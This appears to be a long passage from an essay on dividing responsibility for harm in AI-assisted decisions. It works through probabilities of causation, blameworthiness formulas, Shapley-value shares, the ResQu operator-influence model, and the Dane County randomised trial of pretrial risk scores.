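In the example so far, everyone knows what would have happened otherwise, but usually we have only statistics about many cases. The probability of necessity is the probability that a harm that occurred would not have happened without a given cause. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) work out how much we can learn about this probability from statistics.

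Let p₁ be the probability of the harm with the cause and p₀ the probability without it. Suppose also that there is no confounding, which means that the people exposed to the cause were not already at higher or lower risk for other reasons. The probability of necessity (PN) then has these bounds:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

If the cause raises the risk of harm from p₀ to p₁, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − p₀/p₁. This lower bound is one half when the cause doubles the risk, which is why courts have often looked for a doubling. If the cause never protects anyone from the harm, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the probability equals the lower bound.

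Take a family that the office wrongly flagged at the looser threshold. The two thresholds' false-positive rates give p₁ = 0.12 for the looser one and p₀ = 0.04 for the strict one. There is no confounding because both thresholds apply to the same people. Monotonicity holds too, since anyone who scores above the strict threshold also scores above the looser one. The probability that the strict threshold would have spared this family is therefore exactly

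1 − 380/1,140 = 2/3.

The office can answer even more precisely by looking up the family's score. The strict threshold would have spared the family if the score lies between the two thresholds, but not if it lies above both. The two-thirds figure is right only for someone who doesn't know the score.

Now suppose the family blames the model instead, and an expert testifies that a better one would have halved the false positives at the looser threshold, from 1,140 to 570. The lower bound is 1 − 570/1,140, or one half. But monotonicity may fail, because a different model can flag different people. If the better model's 570 false positives are all among the 1,140 people the present model wrongly flags, it would have avoided wrongly flagging half of those people. If none are, it would have avoided wrongly flagging all 1,140. We therefore know only that the probability lies between one half and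 one.

Harm can thus be easier to attribute to a threshold than to a model. Anyone with the scores can work out what a different threshold would have done, but "a better model" could be any of many models, which would not all treat this family the same way. If the replacement exists, the office can run it on the family's file and get a definite answer. Just knowing how many false positives the two models share would help. If 400 of the replacement's 570 false positives were people whom the present model also wrongly flags, the probability that the replacement would have spared this family would be 1 − 400/1,140, or 65%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) applies the same principle more generally, using whatever is known about the causal structure to narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds.

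These figures all concern the flag, not the harm. If screeners sometimes investigate families that the tool hasn't flagged, the strict threshold was less likely to have spared this family an investigation than to have spared it a flag. The gap is often wider for misses. The looser threshold would have caught 100 of the 200 people whom the strict one misses, so the probability of its catching any given one is one half. If one of the 200 is a child who died, and an investigation prevents such deaths half the time, the probability that the looser threshold would have saved the child is one quarter.

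Confounding can also make a good experiment misleading about a single case. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a painkiller and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The trial alone suggests a probability of necessity of 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who did not take it.

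Together, the two sets of figures show that the drug killed this patient. According to the trial, 28 of every 2,000 patients would die without the drug. In the group of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 28 of those who didn't take it died. Those 28 deaths account for everyone in the group who would have died without the drug, so the two users who died would otherwise have lived. The numbers are contrived, but the problem is real. A trial of a screening tool measures its effect on the average case, and the cases in which screeners choose to follow the tool may be quite different.

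### Errors that a human would also have made

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) presents a framework for systems in which the AI decides by itself when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. It defines a policy's blameworthiness as the amount by which the policy raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, which here is letting humans decide everything. If the policy doesn't raise that probability, its blameworthiness is zero. The framework then discounts blameworthiness for any savings in cost.

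One way to classify a single error is to establish first whether it would also have happened with a human deciding alone. If so, the error is "inevitable", and if not, it is "avoidable". An inevitable error is "flagged" if the AI had asked for human review and "unflagged" if it hadn't. "Flagged" in this sense doesn't mean that a score was above a threshold.

| Type of error | Who is responsible |
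|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI asked for review | The human who decided |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not ask | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |

The framework's main merit is that it holds the designer of the review rule partly responsible for the error. In the screening office, if screeners never open files that score below the threshold, that designer is whoever set the threshold. Holding "the AI" responsible is less helpful, since software cannot answer for anything. In practice, its share of the responsibility would have to go to the developer or the organisation using the tool.

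Qi and colleagues tried the framework on a dataset of 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A weak image classifier served as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable without review and 2 were inevitable after review. Under the framework, the simulated doctor is therefore responsible for 2 errors, and the AI and the rule's designer for the other 156, including 83 that the doctor would also have made.

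Qi and colleagues admit that blaming the AI for these 83 errors "may seem counterintuitive", because asking for review would have changed nothing, but they argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether human help might reduce the risk. This is a reasonable judgement about conduct, because the designer of an overconfident system is like a screener who never opens a file. But the 83 errors don't belong in a count of the harm the review rule caused. Under the but-for test, better referral could have prevented at most 73 of the 158, or 46%.

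A more serious problem is that the framework holds operators responsible only for mistakes they would have made without the AI. Suppose the AI asks for review and the doctor, through automation bias, accepts its wrong answer, but would have been right without seeing it. Because a human deciding alone would not have made the error, the framework classes it as avoidable and blames the AI and the rule's designer, even though the AI asked for help. The X-ray test could hardly have exposed this problem, since it used an image classifier as the doctor, and an image classifier has no tendency to defer to another one.

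The results also depend heavily on treating human decisions as the standard. In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. Qi and colleagues compared the new grades with the original human ones, found an agreement score of 0.478 out of 1, and took the remaining 0.522 as the blameworthiness of using the AI. This method assumes the original grades were correct, so every disagreement counted against GPT-4, even if it had graded the essay better.

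### What the person knew, and what care would have cost

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, averaged over the situations the person considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

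Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. If p is the probability of the harm given what the person did, and p′ the probability under some alternative, the person's blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

(p − p′) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

If the alternative was no safer, the result is zero, and if its cost was no higher, there is no discount. N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. A person's overall blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative. The discount explains why we don't usually blame someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying.

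Suppose a screener's unread approval gives an innocent family a 90% chance of an investigation. Reading the file for ten minutes would reduce this to 40%, and fifty minutes of inquiries would reduce it to 20%. With N set at 60 minutes, the screener's blameworthiness is 0.5 × 50/60, or 0.42, for not reading the file, and 0.7 × 10/60, or 0.12, for not making the inquiries. The overall blameworthiness is the larger figure, 0.42. An organisation that makes it harder for its operators to be careful therefore reduces their blame. The formula would greatly reduce the blame of the case managers who faced discipline for departing from naviHealth's predictions. It doesn't transfer the difference to their employer, but one can apply it separately to the employer's decision to impose the rule. The formula's weak point is N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept is somewhat subjective.

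The probabilities are normally those the person had before acting, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow others. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and sincerely thinks it safe, it seems fairer to use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them. Likewise, an office that could have worked out from the base rate how many families it would wrongly flag should not benefit from failing to do so.

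This standard has an odd result in the overdetermined case. A careless screener who believes the approval is decisive is blameworthy when judged by that belief. But a diligent screener would have learned from the manual and the file that the default would start the investigation anyway. Judged by what the careless screener should have known, approving the flag made no difference, so the blame disappears. It seems better to use the screener's actual beliefs here, since ignorance shouldn't excuse the screener just because the harm would have happened anyway. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) offers rival definitions of both the causal and the knowledge conditions for responsibility, so none of these formulas is settled.

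When several people check the same case, each may deserve little blame by this measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each justifiably expects the others to overfish, each one's catch hardly affects the outcome, and their individual degrees of blameworthiness may add up to much less than 1. As a group, though, they could have prevented the collapse, so their collective blameworthiness is close to 1. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) defines blameworthiness for the group first and then apportions it to the members.

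British face matching has a similar structure, because two people must check each possible match. If each checker believes the other catches 90% of false matches, approving a false match seems to raise the risk of a wrongful police action by at most 10 percentage points. Each is then only slightly to blame when both approve it, although either could have stopped it. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on how many false matches checkers actually catch.

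## How can total harm be divided into shares?

An inquiry into the screening office may focus less on one family than on everyone the office wrongly investigated that year. Its members may want to divide the total harm among the developer, the office and its staff, much as juries in some courts assign percentages of fault.

Suppose a reviewer sees every flag and can reverse it before an investigation begins. This year the reviewer reversed nothing, so the office investigated all 1,140 people whom the tool had wrongly flagged. To work out how many of these cases were due to each part of the decision, we need a reference case, an alternative to compare with what happened. Ours combines a better model, the strict threshold and a careful reviewer. The better model makes half as many false positives at either threshold and finds just as many people with the condition. The careful reviewer reverses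 half of the false flags and none of the correct ones. In the reference case, the office would have wrongly investigated 95 people, which leaves an excess of 1,045 to divide.

| Model | Threshold | Reviewer | People wrongly investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Strict | Careful | 95 |
| Deployed | Strict | Careful | 190 |
| Better | Loose | Careful | 285 |
| Better | Strict | Reverses nothing | 190 |
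| Deployed | Loose | Careful | 570 |
| Deployed | Strict | Reverses nothing | 380 |
| Better | Loose | Reverses nothing | 570 |
| Deployed | Loose | Reverses nothing | 1,140 |

The deployed model doubles the number of wrongful investigations, the loose threshold triples it, and the careless review doubles it again, so together they multiply it by 12.

### Three ways to measure a share

We could start from what happened and correct one part at a time. The better model alone would have spared 570 people, the strict threshold alone 760 and the careful reviewer alone 570. These figures add up to 1,900, more than the number of people the office wrongly investigated.

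We could also start from the reference case and make one part worse at a time. The deployed model then adds 95 cases, the loose threshold adds 190, and the careless reviewer adds 95. These increases total 380, which leaves most of the excess unexplained.

Correcting the parts one after another does account for the whole excess, but the split depends on the order. The strict threshold spares 760 people if it comes first, 380 if it comes second and 190 if it comes last. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For part j out of n parts it is

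φ_j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every combination of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the excess when only the parts in S differ from the reference case. The deployed model adds 95 cases to the reference case, 285 if the threshold is already loose, 190 if the reviewer is already careless and 570 if both are true. The first and last of these situations each arise in two of the six orders, so the model's value is

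(2 × 95 + 285 + 190 + 2 × 570) / 6 ≈ 301.

| | Model | Threshold | Reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases avoided by correcting this part alone | 570 | 760 | 570 | 1,900 |
| Cases added by this part alone | 95 | 190 | 95 | 380 |
| Shapley value | 301 | 443 | 301 | 1,045 |
| Shapley value as a share of the excess | 29% | 42% | 29% | 100% |

An office deciding what to fix first needs the top row, because it shows what each repair would achieve. The second row shows how much harm each part would do in an otherwise well-run office. Shapley values are useful mainly when the shares have to add up to the total harm, for example when several parties must split a compensation bill.

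A mathematical result supports choosing the Shapley value over other rules whose shares add up to the total. As Friedenberg and Halpern explain, Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, renaming the parties doesn't change their shares, and a party that adds at least as much to every combination in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share in the first. These conditions are reasonable but not compulsory. Because the three parts multiply, we could instead divide the harm in proportion to the logarithms of 2, 3 and 2, which gives 28%, 44% and 28%.

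### Why the shares can exceed 100%

In epidemiology, a factor's attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. In the office, this fraction is 50% for the model, 67% for the threshold and 50% for the reviewer, which adds up to 167%.

To see where the extra comes from, sort the 1,140 people by what it took to harm them. Assume that correcting a part never harms anyone new, and that nobody could have come to harm by two separate routes. The eight totals then imply that 95 people would have faced an investigation even in the reference case. Another 380 were harmed because of exactly one part, 475 because of two parts together and 190 because of all three. Correcting any one part would have spared a person in the last group, so that person counts three times:

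380 + 2 × 475 + 3 × 190 = 1,900.

The parts interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the state of another. The Shapley value counts each harmed person once and divides the harm to that person equally among the parts that were needed to cause it.

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a model of component causes that treats disease in the same way. A case occurs when every cause in a set is present, and removing any one of them prevents it. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited disorder that leads to intellectual disability in people who eat normal amounts of phenylalanine, a constituent of protein. The gene and the diet are each responsible for nearly all of the disability. Forcing the two fractions to add up to 100% would understate how much disability a change of diet can prevent. Epidemiologists therefore accept totals above 100%, since they mostly want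 to know how many cases each intervention would prevent.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, get a similar total for Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that it leads to harm and the severity of that harm. They estimate that better oversight alone would have cut the loss by 83% and better testing alone by 90%. These cuts can add up to 173% because each is estimated on its own, but the inputs are weak because Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% chance of failure from a single loss and assume the effect of better oversight.

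Interaction can also make attributable fractions add up to less than the total harm. In the earlier overdetermination case, removing only the screener's approval or only the office's default would have spared nobody, so both attributable fractions are zero. The Shapley value assigns half the harm to each.

### Who chooses the reference case?

All these figures depend on the reference case, and each party has an obvious argument for changing it. The developer can say no better model existed at the time. The office can say the loose threshold was the right policy, and the reviewer can say they had no time to read the files. If an inquiry accepts one of these arguments, that party's share becomes zero and the others' shares grow.

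| Change to the reference case | Excess | Model | Threshold | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,045 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| No better model was available | 950 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| The loose threshold was right | 855 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The reviewer had no time to read files | 950 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| The reviewer should have caught every false flag | 1,140 | 19% | 28% | 53% |

The last row shows how an impossible standard can shift responsibility to the operator. The reviewer did the same thing as in the first row, but the share rises from 29% to 53%.

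The office's argument is stronger than it looks, because the table counts only people wrongly investigated and leaves out the 100 misses that the loose threshold avoided. With the deployed model and the careless reviewer, the loose threshold added 7.6 wrongful investigations for each miss it avoided. With the better model and the careful reviewer, it would have added only 1.9. So an office that regards a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful investigation should have chosen the strict threshold given the model and reviewer it had, but the loose one if both had been better. An inquiry that shares this view can't assume that the strict threshold belongs in the reference case.

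The shares also depend on how we group the parts. If the office sets both the threshold and the time for review, we might treat them as one party's decision. The model's Shapley value then rises from 29% to 32%, although the model hasn't changed.

The mathematics does not determine which alternative to use. Friedenberg and Halpern say that one could judge people by their own beliefs and costs, but that society may decide other standards are more reasonable. The best standards are probably duties that existed before the harm, such as an accuracy requirement in the contract or a minimum review time in the manual. These are harder to tailor to a preferred answer than a standard chosen afterwards, and someone other than the parties should choose between them. It would also help to publish the totals for all eight combinations. The parties may agree on those even if they disagree about the split,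 and anyone can use them to recalculate the shares with a different reference case.

### When one part changes another

The calculation so far treats the three parts as independent. But the loose threshold also raised the number of flags from 680 to 1,540, which may be why the reviewer stopped reading files. If the reviewer would have been careful under the strict threshold, keeping that threshold would have cut wrongful investigations from 1,140 to 190, sparing 950 people rather than 760.

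*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to calculate how much of this effect comes through the reviewer. Its method is for cases in which several people or AI systems act over time. It first changes only the later actions to what they would have been after a different decision, and then changes everything else. In the office, careful review spares 570 people while the threshold is still loose, and tightening the threshold spares another 380, so by this method 60% of the effect comes through the reviewer. Tightening the threshold first would spare 760 people and careful review another 190, so only 20% would come through the reviewer. The shares always add up to the whole effect, but their sizes depend on the order the method fixes.

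Earlier formal work covered parts of this problem. Friedenberg and Halpern's method allows each person only one action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) extended the theory of actual causation to agents who act repeatedly and see only part of the situation.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their method on a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI recommended a treatment, which a clinician could override. In one simulation, the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. The method attributes 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done next, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. It then uses Shapley values to split the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI.

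A clinician may be able to predict how a patient will respond to a drug but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the patient's new condition. If we excuse the clinician from predicting the AI's later recommendations, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the decision at the tenth step. The remaining 26.5% doesn't automatically belong to anyone, though some of it could go to whoever introduced the AI without preparing the clinician for it.

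The clinician's and the AI's effects interacted strongly in these simulations. When the researchers measured the two effects separately, their sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley values summed to the joint effect, as they must by definition. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

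Real hospital records would give less certain results. Several causal models can fit the same records but give different predictions of what would have happened after a different treatment. The researchers choose between them by making an assumption about how chance affects each step, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

### How much does the operator contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human share without a reference case. They ask how much uncertainty about the action remains once we know the tool's output. If X is the operator's action and Y is the output, the human share is

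H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of X, a standard measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains when Y is known. The share is 0% if the output completely determines the action and 100% if the two are unrelated.

The reviewer who approves every flag therefore has a share of zero. With the same model and the loose threshold, the careful reviewer would approve 970 of the 1,540 flags and reverse 570. The uncertainty about whether the office investigates a given case is 0.459 bits, of which 0.146 bits remain once we know whether the tool flagged it. The careful reviewer's share is 0.146/0.459, or 32%. But a reviewer who reversed 570 flags at random would have the same share. The formula measures how much influence the reviewer has, regardless of whether it helps or harms, so a low share does not excuse careless work.

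Douer and Meyer partly address this by calculating a theoretical share, the share of a rational operator who makes the best use of the tool. If careful review is the best use of the office's tool, the theoretical share is 32%, and the careless reviewer's share is well below that. For a weapon that identifies targets, they calculate that the theoretical share drops below 20% when the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has any real influence.

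The measure has a weakness when an organisation sets the threshold, because Douer and Meyer treat the preset cut-off as part of the automation and so give the policy no share of its own. The cut-off still affects the human share, because operators who disagree with it have more reason to depart from the tool's output. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is under 10% if the two use similar criteria, and between 40% and 50% if their criteria differ by a factor of more than ten.

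*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and the cleaning fluid ruins a tank of milk, but more than 99.9% of alerts are correct. An operator who suspects a false alert can climb up and look, but the delay costs 750 shekels. Even when the operator is suspicious, the alert is 99.8% likely to be right. Wrongly cleaning a tank costs about 5,040 shekels, so obeying the alert has an expected cost of only about 11 shekels. The best policy is always to obey, and the operator's theoretical share is zero.

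The researchers then described to five people at the factory an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, the chief financial officer and the quality manager all held the operator fully responsible. The control-room operator who answered the questionnaire assigned little responsibility. Douer and colleagues interpret this as observers blaming a person for something the situation explains, but they call the answers anecdotal.

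The managers had an argument, since the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation includes only obeying the alert or inspecting the tank, and a call would have cost less than an inspection. But with one alert in 4,000 false, calling after every alert would save only about 1.3 shekels per alert. The operator's decision was reasonable, but pressing the button was still a but-for cause of the loss, so a share of zero is a misleading answer to whether the operator caused it.

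Laboratory experiments provide better evidence. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) found that the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's behaviour and their sense of responsibility. The main exception was that people with poor ability relied too little on a much better system. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) put 60 students into pairs. One student used an alert system to help decide whether items were defective, while the other watched. Each pair used both an accurate system and a weaker one.

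| | Accurate system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items detected by the system | 87% | 69% |
| Predicted human share | 12% | 69% |
| Measured human share | 49% | 81% |
| Responsibility as rated by the person deciding (1–7) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Responsibility as rated by the observer (1–7) | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Observers distinguished less between the two systems than the people using them did. This supports the idea that managers give too little attention to a tool's quality. But observers did not assign users significantly more responsibility overall, and with the weaker system they assigned slightly less. The experiment therefore only modestly supports the claim that managers generally blame operators too much.

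Averages over many decisions are also of limited use in judging a single one. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) give the example of the Swiss bank UBS, whose chief executive resigned in 2011 after the bank had failed to act on an automated warning about a rogue trader. For such cases they propose two measures. One compares the conclusion justified by all the evidence with the conclusions justified by the system's evidence alone and by the person's own evidence alone. The closer it is to the system's, the smaller the human share. The other measures how reasonable the chosen action was, using the formula

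e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action),

where U is the expected benefit. This second measure has a technical problem, because the answer depends on the unit. If the chosen action was worse by one unit, its score is 37%. If we measure the same benefits in units ten times as large, the score becomes 90%. An inquiry would have to justify its unit before it could use the result.

### Do Shapley values blame whoever contributes most?

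Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that Shapley values can assign more blame to people just because they contribute more to a task. Suppose two reviewers are equally careful, but one handles four fifths of the flags. If the reference case is an office that never makes a mistake, Shapley values assign that reviewer four times the other's share of the harm.

This objection is about which total we divide. If we count only the mistakes a careful reviewer would have caught, and both reviewers were careful, each gets a share of zero. The framework Qi and colleagues prefer also relies on a reference case, in which a human decides everything alone.

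We can also divide blameworthiness instead of the number of cases. Friedenberg and Halpern do this with Shapley values, again discounting for the cost of acting differently. In their example, five of the seven members of a committee vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two of the five have the same beliefs, but changing their vote would cost one of them 2,000 units and the other 500. The first has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.073 and the second has 0.120, because the second could have voted differently at a lower cost. A member who voted for the bill still gets 0.022 because they could have pressured the others.

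Blame also differs from contribution because it can depend on knowledge. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argues that a group is to blame for an outcome only if it had a way to prevent it and knew what that way was. A developer whose model caused many false flags might therefore account for a large share of the cases but deserve little blame, if nobody could have known how to build a better model.

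A deeper objection is that some harm may not divide at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients, not from a certain amount of each. The comparison applies to the 190 people the office would have spared if any one of the three parts had been better. Giving each part a third of those cases is a convention for when there is no reason to treat the parts differently, but often there is one. For example, if the office knew that its reviewer had stopped reading files and did nothing, it should bear more than an equal share.

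## How can we find out what the tool changed?

The shares in the last section came from eight totals, one for each combination of model, threshold and reviewer. A real office runs only one combination, so somebody has to estimate the other seven totals. The most basic comparison is between the office with its tool and the same office without it.

The tool changes an outcome only when a screener acts differently because of it, so its accuracy alone isn't enough to measure its effect. At the strict threshold, the office's tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people with the condition. If the screeners would have investigated 280 of those 300 anyway, the tool leads them to at most 20 more people, and to none if they ignore the flags. A cruder tool that correctly flagged only 100 people could do more good if the screeners would have overlooked most of them. Likewise, a false positive harms a family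 only if the screener would otherwise have left the family alone.

Accuracy figures from a tool already in use can also mislead because a correct flag can look like a false positive. If an investigation leads to help that keeps a child safe, the records show a flag but no harm.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 750 of 1,000 people awaiting trial and holds the other 250. Of those released, 225 commit a new crime. A developer says its tool would have picked out 100 of the 250 as safe to release. We can't check this claim against the court's records, because nobody knows what those 100 people would have done if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which we see outcomes only for cases that were decided one way. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) treat it as the main obstacle to evaluating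 bail decisions, and cite a 2017 paper on it by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

Without some assumption about how the 100 would have behaved if released, the number who would have offended could be anything from 0 to 100. Assuming that they would have behaved like released people with the same age, charges and record may understate how dangerous they were, because the judge may have held them for reasons that the file leaves out, such as a threat made in court. If so, the developer's estimate is too optimistic.

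Researchers can learn a little more by comparing judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies, including one by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), that rely on courts assigning cases more or less at random to judges who differ in strictness. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 people and 140 of those released offend, while a lenient judge with similar cases releases 800 and 180 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, then 40 of the extra 100 people offended. The comparison provides evidence about people whom some judges hold and others release, but not about people whom even the lenient judge would hold. It fails if the two judges worry about different things.

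Studies of past decisions can also show whether there is room for improvement. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting pretrial misconduct. The estimate doesn't show whether those judges would correct their mistakes if they saw a score.

The screening office has the same problem. It learns the truth about the families it investigates but learns about the others only if harm comes to light, so no real office would know that it had missed exactly 200 cases.

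### Safe, preventable and risky cases

A person's potential outcomes are what would happen to them under each possible decision, though only one of these ever happens. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses potential outcomes to sort people awaiting trial into three groups. In the table, "offence" means the outcome being studied, such as a new crime or a missed court date.

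| Group | If released | If held |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No offence | No offence |
| Preventable | Offence | No offence |
| Risky | Offence | Offence |

People in the last group can offend even when "held", because some people commit crimes in jail, and in practice "held" often means that the judge demands bail money, which some people pay. Imai and colleagues assume that nobody belongs to a fourth group, people who would offend only if the judge were strict. They admit that this assumption could be wrong if paying bail leaves someone so short of money that they commit a crime.

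A helpful score would make judges stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. Nobody can be certain which group a person belongs to, but a randomised trial can still show the direction of the effect. If fewer offences occur when judges see the score, and the score can affect offences only through their decisions, then on balance it must have made them stricter in preventable cases.

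The groups also matter for attribution, because when a released person offends, the release was a but-for cause only if the case was preventable. Using data from Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues estimate that 67% of people would attend court even if released without payment, 6% would attend only if they had to pay bail of up to about $1,000, 7% would need a higher bail, and 20% would miss a court date regardless. So of the 33% who would miss court if released without payment, a high bail would have prevented 13 in 33, or 39%, from doing so. This 39% is the average probability of necessity for the decision to release them rather than set a high bail. The estimate assumes that the data include everything the judge knew that also predicts behaviour. Imai and colleagues doubt this, because the judge sometimes heard about jobs and family ties that the data leave out.

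### The Dane County trial

The data come from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people shortly after arrest. The PSA uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime. These outputs are the model's part of the tool. A second formula, which is largely a policy choice, combines them with the county's own policies to recommend either a signature bond (release on a written promise to return) or cash bail.

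Clerks calculated the scores for every eligible case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details. When the judge had the scores, the lawyers on both sides had access to them too, so the trial measured the effect of bringing the scores into the hearing, which may include their effect on the lawyers' arguments.

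The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Two early analyses, by Imai and colleagues and by Ben-Michael and colleagues, used 1,891 cases from its first year, or about 40% of the total. They included only each person's first hearing.

| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |

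The judge's decisions matched the recommendation slightly more often when the judge had seen it, but the overall use of bail hardly changed. Imai and colleagues also found weak signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men at higher risk of violent crime. If that is right, the scores widened an existing gap between the sexes. They had no clear effect on racial differences.

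*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) later reported the full results and found that the scores shifted decisions modestly. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the scores were shown and 58% when they were hidden. But 28% of people in the first half of the trial committed a new crime, against 27% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

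They offer two explanations, both of which they call guesses. The scores may have predicted behaviour poorly, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail decisions may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would offend after one bail decision but not after a stricter one.

A rough calculation shows how much the second explanation matters. Of every 1,000 people with a new-crime score of 5, about 130 more got cash bail because of the scores. If 5% of those 130 were deterrable, the extra bail stopped six or seven people from offending, too few for a trial of this size to detect. Even a perfect score could have achieved little if the bail decision made so little difference. This also means that when someone in Dane County commits a crime after release, the release probably wasn't a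 but-for cause. If 5% of people are deterrable and about 28% offend, stricter bail would have prevented fewer than one in five of the crimes.

The county did not wait for these results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

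### Errors that cancel out

The trial can show whether the scores reduced the judge's errors, even though nobody can count those errors. A miss here is a signature bond for someone who then offends, which the records show. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, which they do not. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues gets round this by looking only at the difference between the two halves of the trial. With new crime as the outcome, the raw counts give these percentages of each half:

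| | Scores hidden | Scores shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.38% | 21.31% | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.39% | 53.06% | +0.67 |
| Cash bail, so behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 25.24% | 25.63% | +0.39 |

Some share of people, s, would commit no new crime if given a signature bond. We don't know s, but because the case number decided who was in which half, it should be the same in both, apart from chance. In each half, these people either got a signature bond or needlessly faced cash bail. Therefore

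52.39% + false positives with scores hidden = s = 53.06% + false positives with scores shown.

Since s drops out, showing the scores reduced false positives by 0.67 percentage points, however many there were. Misses fell by 1.07 points, so total errors fell by 1.74 points.

If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a miss, the change in total harm is

change in misses − ℓ × change in correct signature bonds.

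Here ℓ is the ratio c_FP/c_FN from the threshold rule.

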